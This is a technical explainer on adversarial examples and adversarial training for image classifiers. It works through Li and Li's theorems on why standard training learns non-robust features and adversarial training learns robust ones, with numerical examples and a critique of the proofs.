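# What standard and adversarial training provably learn from robust and non-robust features

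## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the models used to study them

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard case is a neural network that classifies images. A change too small for a person to notice can switch its label for a photograph of a cat from "cat" to "truck". Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed inputs instead of the original ones. It helps only in part, and researchers are still studying why. In one line of theory, researchers create artificial data in which they choose the patterns that predict the label, train a small network on it, and prove which of those patterns the network learns to use.

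The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate; the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) formally define an adversarial example for an input X with label y as a changed input X̃ such that ‖X̃ − X‖∞ ≤ ε and the network's largest output at X̃ belongs to a class other than y.

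Three error rates follow from this. The same two authors set them out in a second paper, Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, where the radius has the symbol δ. For a classifier f with labels +1 and −1:

- clean test error is the probability that f gives the wrong sign on a fresh input X;
- robust test error is the probability that f gives the wrong sign somewhere within distance ε of a fresh input X;
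- robust training error is the share of training inputs that have a wrongly classified point within distance ε.

Accuracy is one minus error. Robust error is never lower than clean error on the same data, because a perturbation of size zero is always allowed.

Small shifts in many coordinates can together flip the prediction of even a linear classifier. Suppose each input has 101 coordinates, the first equal to the label y and the other hundred each equal to 0.1·y. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on each of the others. For an input with label +1, the sum is 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2, so the prediction is correct. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to ε = 0.2 can lower the first to 0.8 and each of the others to −0.1. The sum becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the prediction flips. In general, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers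 a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.2 × 11 = 2.2.

If each coordinate also carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, the weights in this example are the best possible for clean data. They give a clean error of about 0.2%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. Under attack, the classifier that uses every coordinate does worse, with a robust error of about 61% compared with about 5.5% for the one that uses only the first.

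### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Standard training is gradient descent on the loss at the original training inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximization inside that minimization. With network weights θ and loss L, the goal is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over inputs x and labels y. The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice the algorithm alternates. It perturbs the current training inputs against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights at the perturbed inputs, and repeats with fresh perturbations.

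The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier, the one used above, but not for a network, so attacks on networks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, x + ε·sgn(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and moves the point back inside the allowed region after each one. PGD could in principle miss a much worse perturbation. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

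If the worst-case loss is low, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify an input. But training can enforce this only on the training set, which doesn't guarantee that it holds for new inputs.

### Robust and non-robust features

A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the label after any allowed perturbation. A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean inputs, but an allowed perturbation can erase or reverse it. In the linear example, the first coordinate is robust because the perturbation only lowers it from 1 to 0.8, while each of the other hundred coordinates is non-robust.

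*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features. In this framework, a feature is any function f from inputs to numbers. It is useful if its product with the label, y·f(x), is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst perturbation of each x. Standard training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will learn non-robust features along with robust ones, and an attack works by flipping the sign of the non-robust ones.

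Ilyas and colleagues drew their evidence from altered training sets. In one experiment, they rebuilt each CIFAR-10 image to match the original only in the features that an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy on clean test images and substantial accuracy under attack. When they used a standardly trained network for the rebuilding, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. They also trained networks on adversarial examples with the attack's wrong labels, and those networks did well on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example arises from non-robust features, and they cite a construction of some that do not. No one can list the robust and non-robust features of a photograph, so the theorems use synthetic data.

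### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can itself fail by overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack at radius 8/255, continuing well past the usual stopping point. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Over the same period, the loss on perturbed training images kept falling, robust training accuracy kept rising, and clean test accuracy rose slightly from 86.1% to 86.6%.

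This combination of low robust error on the training set and high robust error on fresh data is called robust overfitting. Training and testing used the same attack, so a weak training attack does not explain it. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other image datasets and with several learning-rate schedules. Wider networks did better overall but still lost robustness late in training. Early stopping worked at least as well as any standard remedy they tried on its own, and only combining it with extra unlabelled images gave clearly better results.

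A later dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), reports the same peak and fall for a smaller residual network, along with a two-level training method whose learning curve shows no such fall. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), test images that lose their robustness late in training lose the margin around them, but the network still classifies their clean versions correctly.

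The leading models have improved greatly since 2020, but their robust accuracy is still far below their clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The leaderboard rows are as of April 2026. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and is for a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution.

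| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, reference model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.8 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% | 31.9 |
| Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 |

The top two robust accuracies are unusually high. Across 98 robust models at this setting, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. Their clean accuracy was 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may find more errors. For example, *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%, but RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, after a stronger attack.

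Much of the progress came from data. The leaderboard's top model used 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images for one of their smaller transformers. It reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against PGD with the CIFAR-10 training set alone, and 94.4% and 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. They used the last checkpoint of each run, with no early stopping.

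The differences in the table are between clean and robust accuracy on test images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalization gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. Leaderboards do not include this gap, so a 20-point difference between clean and robust test accuracy does not by itself show how much a model has overfitted.

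Li and Li (2025) call the combination that Rice and colleagues observed "clean generalization and robust overfitting", or CGRO. They define it as clean test error and robust training error both going to zero as the input dimension grows, while robust test error stays above some positive constant. This is an idealization, since a real clean test error of 13% is not close to zero, but it specifies what a theory has to explain. Proving that adversarial training ends with almost no robust test error does not explain CGRO, and any proof that it ends in memorization must still allow for the robustness that adversarial training does provide. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys explanations based on the dynamics of training, the amount of labelled data that robust learning needs, and the limited expressive power of networks.

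### Patch data and the two-layer network

Most theorems about training dynamics use synthetic data from the patch data model. An input is a list of vectors, called patches, which represent the small regions of an image that a convolutional network scans. Each patch contains a feature, noise or both.

Most of this work uses a version from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020). They studied why averaging several networks raises accuracy even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. In their experiments the benefit vanished on Gaussian-like inputs, so they built data with more structure. Each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In the simplest case, 80% of examples show both features of their class, 10% show only the first, and 10% show only the second.

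A network trained on such data quickly learns one of the two features for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the missing feature, so it fits them using the random noise unique to each example, which is called noise memorization. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stops at 90%. Chance decides which feature each network learns, so an average over several networks covers both. The part relevant to adversarial training is that the feature learned first can stop the network from learning the other, which leaves it to fit the remaining examples by memorization.

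Li and Li's 2024 paper adapted the model by giving each class one robust feature u and one non-robust feature v. Each patch is either α·u + ξ or β·v + ξ, where α and β are positive strengths and ξ is Gaussian noise. The features are unit vectors along coordinate axes, so an ℓ∞ perturbation can change a feature's strength by at most ε in each patch. One of their simulations has a single patch with α = 2, fifteen patches with β = 1, and ε = 1.2. The attack can reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, but it can push the non-robust one from 1 to −0.2 in all fifteen patches. Their 2025 paper uses a variant with two classes and exactly one signal-carrying patch per input. Results in this variant depend on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the norm of the signal divided by the typical norm of the noise in a patch.

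The network is equally spare. For class i its output is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩).

Each weight vector wᵢᵣ is a filter, and training changes only the filters. The network takes the inner product of each filter with every patch xₚ, applies an activation function σ, and sums the results over patches and filters. The network is convolutional because it applies the same filters to every patch.

The activation is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative z, equals z^q / (q·ϱ^(q−1)) between zero and a small threshold ϱ, and is linear with slope 1 above ϱ. Li and Li mostly take q = 3, which makes the slope near zero proportional to z², so a filter slightly aligned with a feature aligns with it faster and faster. Suppose two alignments start at 0.02 and 0.01, and each grows at a rate proportional to its own square, with the same constant. By the time the larger one has grown very large, the smaller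 has only reached 0.02. Under an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is constant for positive z, both would grow at the same rate. The sharp competition between features is therefore an assumption built into the model through q, which matters when interpreting the results.

To follow the competition, the proofs project each filter onto the known features:

w ≈ A·u + B·v + noise.

A measures how much of the robust feature the filter has learned, and B measures how much of the non-robust feature it has learned. Tracking A and B from step to step therefore shows what the network learns. This only makes sense in the feature-learning regime, where weights move far enough to align with particular features. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move and the network acts like a fixed kernel method.

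### What a separation theorem claims

In a provable separation, standard and adversarial training learn different features even though they use the same data, network and random initialization. These results hold with high probability over the random draws when the dimension is large enough.

A low standard training loss does not determine whether a network is robust. Li and Li show this by setting the filters by hand. If every filter points along its class's non-robust feature, scaling up the weights drives the loss towards zero, yet almost every fresh input has an adversarial example. If the filters point along the robust features instead, the loss also goes towards zero, but almost no fresh input has an adversarial example. Since both are solutions of the standard training problem, proving which one gradient descent reaches requires following its path. Their two main theorems do this,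 showing that standard training ends with near-zero clean test error but near-total robust test error, while adversarial training ends with near-zero robust test error.

In simpler models, standard and adversarial training can give the same result. Li and Li note that earlier work found both converge to the same maximum-margin direction for linear classifiers on a mixture of Gaussians with ℓ2 perturbations.

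Before these results, *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proved the first such separation for a two-layer ReLU network, on data in which each input combines a few vectors from a hidden dictionary. In their account, adversarial training purifies the features the network already has rather than replacing them. It removes from each neuron's weights a small "dense mixture" of many dictionary vectors. This mixture hardly affects the network's output on clean inputs but leaves the network open to attack.

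## Why standard training learns many weak features instead of one strong feature

Ilyas and colleagues found that networks pick up non-robust features even when the data also contain robust features that predict the label. Li and Li explain this by the speed of learning. In their synthetic data, either the strong feature or the weak feature alone identifies the class of a clean input almost perfectly. But the weak feature appears in many more patches, and their combined effect on the weights makes the network learn it faster. By the time the network classifies the training set correctly and the gradient almost vanishes, it has learned very little of the strong feature.

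An earlier, statistical explanation is that using the weak features raises accuracy on clean inputs, as in the linear example above. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) analyses similar data, in which the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p. A classifier that uses only this feature has accuracy p, both on clean inputs and under any attack with ε below 1, but the weak features together can do better than p on clean inputs. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), an attack of radius 20/√d is enough to flip all d weak features, so a smaller attack is enough when there are more of them.

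In that model, greater robustness means lower clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports the same trade-off for a linear classifier on two classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Standard training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label. Beyond a certain point, making more of these pixels available raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Li and Li's data don't have this trade-off, because either feature alone gives a clean error near zero. Accuracy therefore can't explain which feature the network learns, so Li and Li examine the path of gradient descent.

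### The two-feature data model

In Li and Li's version of the patch data model, each of k classes has its own robust feature u and non-robust feature v, and the patch dimension d is much larger than k. To generate an input with P patches, one first draws a label y at random, with all classes equally likely, and then splits the patches into a robust group and a non-robust group. Patch p is

- α_p·u_y + ξ_p if it belongs to the robust group;
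- β_p·v_y + ξ_p if it belongs to the non-robust group.

The noise ξ_p has standard deviation σₙ in every coordinate. The strengths α_p and β_p can vary from patch to patch but stay close to their averages, so α and β can stand for typical values.

Li and Li place two conditions on these strengths, which together form their Assumption 2.3:

- Strength: every α_p is much larger than every β_p.
- Density: for some exponent τ, the sum of α_p^τ over the robust patches is much smaller than the sum of β_p^τ over the non-robust patches.

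With τ = 0, the density condition only compares the number of patches in each group. Li and Li take τ to be at least 3, which is much stricter because cubing the strengths favours the strong patches. There must be more than 8 non-robust patches for every robust one if α is twice β, and more than 1,000 if α is ten times β.

The two conditions roughly describe a photograph. A cat's ears and an elephant's trunk are easy to see but fill only a few patches. Most other patches contain texture and background that look like noise to a person. To match this, Li and Li set β to about the length of the noise vector, σₙ√d, so that a non-robust patch looks like noise.

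A filter can still detect the feature in such a patch because the noise is spread over all d coordinates, while v occupies only one. In Li and Li's simulation, d = 100 and σₙ = 0.1, so the noise vector has a length of about 1, the same as β. But the noise along v is only about 0.1, so the feature in a single non-robust patch is ten standard deviations from zero. The feature is "weak" only because a perturbation slightly larger than β can erase it. Li and Li therefore choose ε slightly above β, but far below α.

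### Two solutions with the same training loss

Li and Li's Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 analyze two solutions set by hand, one fragile and one robust. Each solution has one filter per class, with a scale γ that grows without limit. The fragile solution uses the filter γ·v, where v is the class's non-robust feature. In the simulation's data, which have one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1, the correct output is about 15γ and the others are near zero. An attacker with ε = 1.2 can erase v in all fifteen patches and insert another class's v at strength 1.2. The correct output then drops to about zero, and the other class's output rises to about 18γ.

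The robust solution, which uses the filter γ·u instead, is less secure than Proposition 3.2 suggests, because an attacker can also insert another class's robust feature. Suppose the attacker lowers the true class's u by ε and raises another class's u by ε in all P patches. With R robust patches and a large γ, the true class's output is about γR(α − ε), and the other class's output is about γPε. The proof of Proposition 3.2 treats P as a constant and α as much larger than ε, which makes the true class's output larger. With the simulation's values (R = 1, P = 16, α = 2, ε = 1.2), the outputs are 0.8γ for the true class and 19.2γ for the wrong one, so the attack succeeds.

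Increasing α doesn't resolve this while the density condition holds. Withstanding the attack requires α to exceed ε(1 + P/R), but the density condition keeps α below β·N/R, where N is the number of non-robust patches. Since ε > β and P > N, no α can satisfy both bounds.

In the simulation, no classifier could be robust at ε = 1.2. Apart from noise, two inputs from different classes differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, so the point halfway between them is within 1 of both. Whichever label a classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs. The theory avoids this problem by requiring α to be much larger than ε.

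Proposition 3.1 and the theorem about standard training are unaffected, because they require ε to exceed β but don't require a robust solution to exist. The claim that standard training misses an available robust solution is weaker.

### What standard training provably does

Theorem 4.3 is Li and Li's main result on standard training. The weights start as independent Gaussian values with variance 1/d, the number of training examples is polynomial in d, and the learning rate η is small. If d is large enough, then after a number of steps of order poly(d)/η, the following hold with high probability:

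1. The network classifies every training example correctly.
2. It has learned the non-robust features: if zeros replace the robust feature in a fresh input, the network still classifies the input correctly, with an error rate near zero.
3. Its clean test error is near zero.
4. Its robust test error is near one, and a single explicit recipe for the perturbation is enough to show this.

The recipe starts by picking a wrong class y′ at random. In each non-robust patch the attacker adds

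−β_p·v_y + ε·v_y′

and leaves the robust patches alone. This erases the true class's weak feature and inserts the weak feature of class y′. No coordinate changes by more than ε. The robust patches still contain u_y at full strength, but the trained filters barely respond to it. In the version of the theorem without noise, Li and Li prove that the network predicts y′ itself, so the attacker can choose which mistake it makes.

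This perturbation is small only when measured coordinate by coordinate. With the simulation's numbers, its Euclidean length is √(15 × (1² + 1.2²)), or about 6.0, while the noiseless input has length √(2² + 15), or about 4.4. The attack works by making modest changes to many coordinates, much as in the linear example with a hundred weak coordinates.

The perturbation depends on the features and the label but not on the trained network. Two networks trained from different random weights on different samples will therefore both fail on the same perturbed input. Li and Li suggest that this could help explain why an adversarial example built for one network often fools another, which is known as transferability.

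An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested a version of this idea. PGD changed each image, within radius 8/255, to bring its internal representation in one network as close as possible to that of an image from a chosen target class. A second network, with standard training, then classified the changed image. When the first network also had standard training, the second gave the target label in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. When the first network had adversarial training, the rate was only 1% to 11%. For cats pushed towards dogs, the two rates were 71.4% and 11.3%.

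These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the features. Adversarial training makes a network's representation harder to change with a small perturbation, so PGD may have changed it less in the second case. That would also lower the success rate, whichever features the target network used.

### How the weak feature gets ahead

To prove the theorem, Li and Li follow how far each filter has aligned with the two features of its own class, w ≈ A·u + B·v. Their Lemma 5.1 gives the change in A and B at each step of gradient descent:

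A increases by (η/k) · E[(1 − p) · Σ σ′(αA)·α], summed over robust patches;

B increases by (η/k) · E[(1 − p) · Σ σ′(βB)·β], summed over non-robust patches.

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and E is the average over inputs of that class. The factor 1 − p slows learning as p approaches 1. The slope σ′ measures how strongly the filter already responds to a patch.

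At the start, A and B are small and the activation is in its polynomial part, where σ′(z) is proportional to z^(q−1). A robust patch then contributes (αA)^(q−1)·α, which equals α^q·A^(q−1). One factor of α comes from the patch itself, and the other q − 1 come from the slope. The updates simplify to

A increases by c · (Σ α^q) · A^(q−1),

B increases by c · (Σ β^q) · B^(q−1),

with the same c in both. The density condition with τ = q makes the second sum larger than the first.

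Random initialization gives A and B similar starting values, both of order 1/√d for the best-aligned filter, up to logarithmic factors. When q is at least 3, growth accelerates enough to turn a lead in the sums into a very large lead in the weights. Li and Li make this precise with a lemma from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on ensembles. By the time B leaves the polynomial part of the activation, A is still of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

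B then enters the linear part of the activation and grows at a steady rate. The correct output reaches log d within about log(d)/η more steps. With q = 3, A would need about √d/η steps, again up to logarithmic factors, to grow by even a constant factor, so it cannot catch up with B in that time.

After that, the network is confident, with 1 − p at most about 1/d. Each further increase of log d in the output takes about d times as many steps as the one before. So A stays small for any polynomial number of steps, but the theorem doesn't cover training that continues without limit.

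Li and Li work through this argument for noiseless data and an unlimited training set. They mostly sketch it for noisy data and a finite training set. The main extra step is to show that the filters' inner products with the noise remain of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the network relies little on memorization. The rest of the argument then carries over.

### One strong patch against fifteen weak ones

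The simulation uses q = 3 and ϱ = 1, two classes, 100 filters per class, 100 training examples and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum that drives growth is 1 × 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature. The single strong patch contributes eight times as much as any one weak patch, but the fifteen weak patches together contribute almost twice as much as the strong patch.

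The factor c is the same in both updates, so it drops out when one compares them. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, then

1/A₀ − 1/A = (8/15) · (1/B₀ − 1/B),

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting values. The largest of 100 starting alignments is typically about 0.025, so 1/A₀ and 1/B₀ are both about 40. When B reaches 1, the top of the cubic part, the equation gives 1/A = 40 − (8/15) × 39 = 19.2, and A is about 0.052. B has grown fortyfold while A has only doubled.

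At that point, this one filter's response to the fifteen weak patches adds 15 × ⅓ = 5 to the correct output. That alone gives the correct class a probability of about 99.3%, so the factor 1 − p, which scales every update, has fallen from about 0.5 to about 0.007. A filter with A = 0.052 responds to the strong patch by adding only about 0.0004. If an attacker removes the weak feature, the network has almost nothing left with which to identify the class.

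The starting values could reverse this order and let the robust feature dominate, but only if A₀ were more than 15/8 times B₀. With 100 filters, this happens for a given class in roughly one of every 200 random starts. In Li and Li's simulation, the non-robust alignment dominated throughout standard training, as the theory predicts.

### How much depends on the density and the activation

If the strong patch in this example were slightly stronger, standard training would learn the robust feature first. The robust feature's sum is α³, which exceeds the non-robust feature's sum of 15 when α is above about 2.47. At α = 3, for example, the robust feature's sum is 27, and standard training would learn it instead of the non-robust feature. In this model, standard training first learns whichever feature has the larger sum, whether or not it is robust, and the density condition ensures that the non-robust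 feature's sum is larger.

The sum also depends on the activation exponent q, which is a property of the network, not the data. In the table, only q changes, while the fifteen weak patches stay at β = 1 and the strong patch stays at α = 2.

| Exponent q | Sum for the strong patch | Sum for the weak patches | Value of α at which the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 2 | 15 | 15 |
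| 2 | 4 | 15 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 32 | 15 | 1.72 |

With q = 4, the two features are so closely matched that the random starting weights would largely determine which one the network learns. With q = 5, the strong feature has a clear advantage. So the same data can produce either a fragile network or one that relies on the robust feature, depending on the activation's curvature near zero.

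Li and Li's theorem is consistent with this, because it allows q to be any constant from 3 up to τ, the exponent in the density condition. A larger q requires data that satisfy the condition at a larger exponent. For q = 5 and α = 2β, the data must have more than 32 weak patches for every strong one. In effect, the theorem assumes that the weak feature has the larger sum under the activation in use, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. But the theorem also shows that this early advantage becomes almost complete, lasts for any polynomial training time and leaves the network with a robust error near one.

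The density condition also limits how strong the robust feature can be. With one robust patch and q = 3, the ratio α/β must stay below the cube root of the number of weak patches, which is about 2.5 for 15 weak patches and 10 for 1,000. In the detailed proof, the number of patches is a constant, so "much larger" in the strength condition can mean only a moderate constant factor.

In this example, lower exponents weaken the winner-takes-all effect, but the network is still fragile. With an ordinary ReLU, growth doesn't accelerate, and a filter that responds to both kinds of patch moves in the direction 2u + 15v, so the network learns some of the robust feature. But after the theorem's perturbation, the strong patch contributes only 2 × 2 = 4 units to the correct output, while the inserted feature contributes 15 × 1.2 × 15 = 270 to the wrong one. With q = 2, A grows 2.7-fold while B grows fortyfold.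 The exact separation in the theorem, where A stays near its starting size, requires q to be at least 3.

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) also supports the idea that training favors frequent features. It studies gradient descent on a similar two-layer patch network, stopped at a fixed training time. If some features are rare enough in the training set, the network learns only the frequent ones and fits the remaining examples through their noise. A frequent feature there is one that occurs in many examples, whereas in Li and Li's model it occurs in many patches of the same input. Both kinds of frequency affect the gradient similarly, because each occurrence adds a term to the sum.

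The two models differ in what happens after the network learns the weak feature. In Li and Li's data, every input contains both features, so no examples are left for the network to memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li prove in *Feature Purification* that standard training ends in a non-robust solution even on data that have no separate class of dense, weak features.

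## How adversarial training shifts learning to the robust feature

In standard training, the gradient almost vanishes before the network has learned much of the strong feature. In adversarial training, the attack cancels the weak feature in the training inputs, so the loss and its gradient stay large until the network has learned something that the attack can't cancel. Li and Li prove a version of this for the same data and network, using a simple attack.

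### An attack that grows with the network

At each step, the algorithm replaces every training input X with the perturbed input

X̃ = X + clip(η̃ · ∇(−F_y)),

where F_y is the output for the correct class, the gradient is taken with respect to the input, and η̃ is the attack's step size. The clip cuts back to ε any coordinate that would change by more than ε. The filters then take an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy loss at X̃, with a much smaller step size η. In the theory η̃ = d^c₀, with c₀ between 0 and 1.

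Li and Li use this single step as an approximation to the exact inner maximization.

The gradient of F_y at a patch is a weighted sum of the filters of class y, and each filter's weight is the activation slope σ′ at that patch. With the cubic activation, the attack therefore lowers the strength of a weak patch from β to β − δ, where

δ = min(ε, η̃ · β² · ΣB³ / ϱ²)

and the sum runs over the class's filters with positive alignment B. While the network has learned little of the weak feature, δ is tiny. It then grows with the cube of B until the clip stops it.

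Unlike the unnormalized step, the fast gradient sign method, a common attack, moves each coordinate by the full ε, however small the gradient is. With ε above β, it would reverse the weak feature from the first training step, and the filters aligned with that feature would stop responding to it. The early growth of the weak feature, described below, therefore depends on the unnormalized step.

### What the theorem states

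Theorem 4.4 has the same setting as the theorem on standard training, including the order of the number of steps. If d is large enough, then with high probability:

1. The network classifies every training example correctly under every perturbation with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.
2. It has learned the robust features: if zeros replace the non-robust feature in a fresh input, the network still classifies the input correctly, with an error rate near zero.
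3. Its robust test error is near zero, where the error counts any perturbation with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The third claim implies low clean test error. In a talk on this work, *Theoretical Understanding of Adversarial Examples*, Li (2025) restates the second claim in terms of the weights, saying that for every class the largest alignment with u far exceeds the largest alignment with v. According to the appendix, the largest A after adversarial training is of order log d, the same order as the largest B after standard training, while the largest B after adversarial training shrinks as a power of d.

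Li and Li state that, as in standard training, the filters learn almost none of the random noise in the training examples. An example's noise gets only a 1/N share of the gradient, where N is the number of training examples, while a feature gets a contribution from every example of its class. This result differs from their 2025 theorem, in which adversarial training ends up fitting the noise.

The proof is less detailed than the one for standard training, because most of its lemmas have only a remark that the argument is similar in place of a full proof.

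### First the weak feature, then the strong one

Lemma 5.2 describes how A and B grow while the filters are still in the polynomial part of the activation. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

A increases by η · A^(q−1) · Σ α^q · (1 − min{ε/α, η̃ΣA^q})^q, summed over robust patches;

B increases by η · B^(q−1) · Σ β^q · (1 − min{ε/β, η̃ΣB^q})^q, summed over non-robust patches.

These updates are the same as in standard training except for one new factor. The minimum is the fraction of the feature that the attack removes, so each patch is now weighted by its remaining strength, raised to the power q.

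In the first phase, both alignments are small and the attack removes almost nothing. The density condition makes the network learn the weak feature faster, as in standard training. This phase ends when ΣB^q reaches the order of 1/η̃. Because ε exceeds β, the attack then removes all of β, and B stops growing.

In the second phase, the network learns the robust feature. The attack can remove at most ε from each robust patch, which leaves α − ε, so the growth of A slows but doesn't stop. The loss stays high because the non-robust feature no longer helps at the perturbed inputs, where the network is close to guessing. The factor 1 − p, which stopped learning in standard training, therefore stays roughly constant. Training continues for the √d/η steps A needs to leave the polynomial part of the activation, and A then grows until the network is confident even at the perturbed inputs.

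The full update in the appendix includes another effect that Lemma 5.2 omits. When a filter has learned some of both features, the attack also subtracts a little of v from the *robust* patches. Training on those patches then lowers the filter's B, so adversarial training can make the filter unlearn part of the weak feature as well as halt its growth.

### The numerical example under attack

The example from the previous section has one strong patch with α = 2, fifteen weak patches with β = 1, and q = 3. The table shows how an attack that removes the same amount δ from every patch changes the sums that drive growth.

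| Amount removed, δ | Strong patch, (2 − δ)³ | Fifteen weak patches, 15 × (1 − δ)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 5.83 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.512 | 0 |

At δ = 1.2, the formula in Lemma 5.2 would give each weak patch a term of (1 − 1.2)³ = −0.008, but the actual contribution is zero because the activation is flat for negative inputs.

The robust feature overtakes the weak one at δ ≈ 0.32, well before the attack is strong enough to erase the weak feature. Subtracting a fixed amount removes a larger share of a weak patch's strength than of a strong patch's, and cubing magnifies the difference. If the radius were below 0.32, the weak feature would stay ahead even at full attack strength.

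The simulation's settings, η̃ = 1,000 and ϱ = 1, also give an estimate of where the weak feature stops growing. The attack removes all of β when ΣB³ = 0.001, so B is about 0.1 if one filter dominates the sum. That filter's response to the fifteen clean weak patches then adds only 15 × 0.1³/3 = 0.005 to the correct output. This gives the correct class a probability of about 50.1%, compared with 99.3% at the corresponding point in standard training. Clean accuracy can still be perfect, because it depends only on which output is larger.

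From there the strong feature grows with a sum of 0.512 instead of 8, so about sixteen times more slowly at the same alignment. These estimates can't predict the number of steps because they follow only the two feature directions, while the real attack also moves the input along the random part of the starting weights.

Li and Li ran the full simulation for 1,000 training steps, with the same data and network as for standard training. Until the phase change near step 150, the network mainly learned the weak feature, with perfect clean test accuracy and zero robust test accuracy. Afterwards, the weak feature grew more slowly, and the strong feature and robust test accuracy began to increase.

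The order of events matches the lemma, but the measured robust accuracy should be interpreted with caution. Li and Li measured it with PGD at ε = 1.2. The previous section showed that at this radius, any classifier fails on at least one of two inputs from different classes. Pairing inputs from the two classes therefore shows that no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above about 50% on these data. A higher measured value would mean that PGD had missed perturbations that cause misclassification.

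### Perturbations spread over all patches

Claim 3 of the theorem covers every perturbation within the radius, including one that adds ε of another class's robust feature to all P patches. The previous section showed that this attack defeats the hand-set robust solution. The trained network relies on the same feature, so the attack may work on it too.

The proof of Theorem 4.4 does not rule it out. Lemma D.28 bounds the wrong class's output using only the alignments of that class's filters with the *true* class's features, and these alignments stay near their small starting values. The bound omits ε times the wrong class's alignment with its own robust feature, although that alignment is of order log d.

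The following calculation, which is not in the paper, puts the term back. Let R be the number of robust patches, and let a_i be the sum of the alignments A over the filters of class i. The attacker subtracts ε·u_y and adds ε·u_j in every patch. These are different coordinates, so both changes are allowed. Once the large alignments are in the linear part of the activation, the outputs are roughly

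- R(α − ε)·a_y for the true class y;
- Pε·a_j for the wrong class j.

Suppose the attacker always targets the class with the largest a_i. The attack then succeeds on inputs of every other class whenever Pε > R(α − ε). As with the hand-set solution, the density condition and ε > β together guarantee this inequality. If all k classes have similar patches, the robust test error is at least about 1 − 1/k, instead of near zero.

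A large enough α would defeat the attack, but only by breaking the density condition, on which the explanation of standard training rests.

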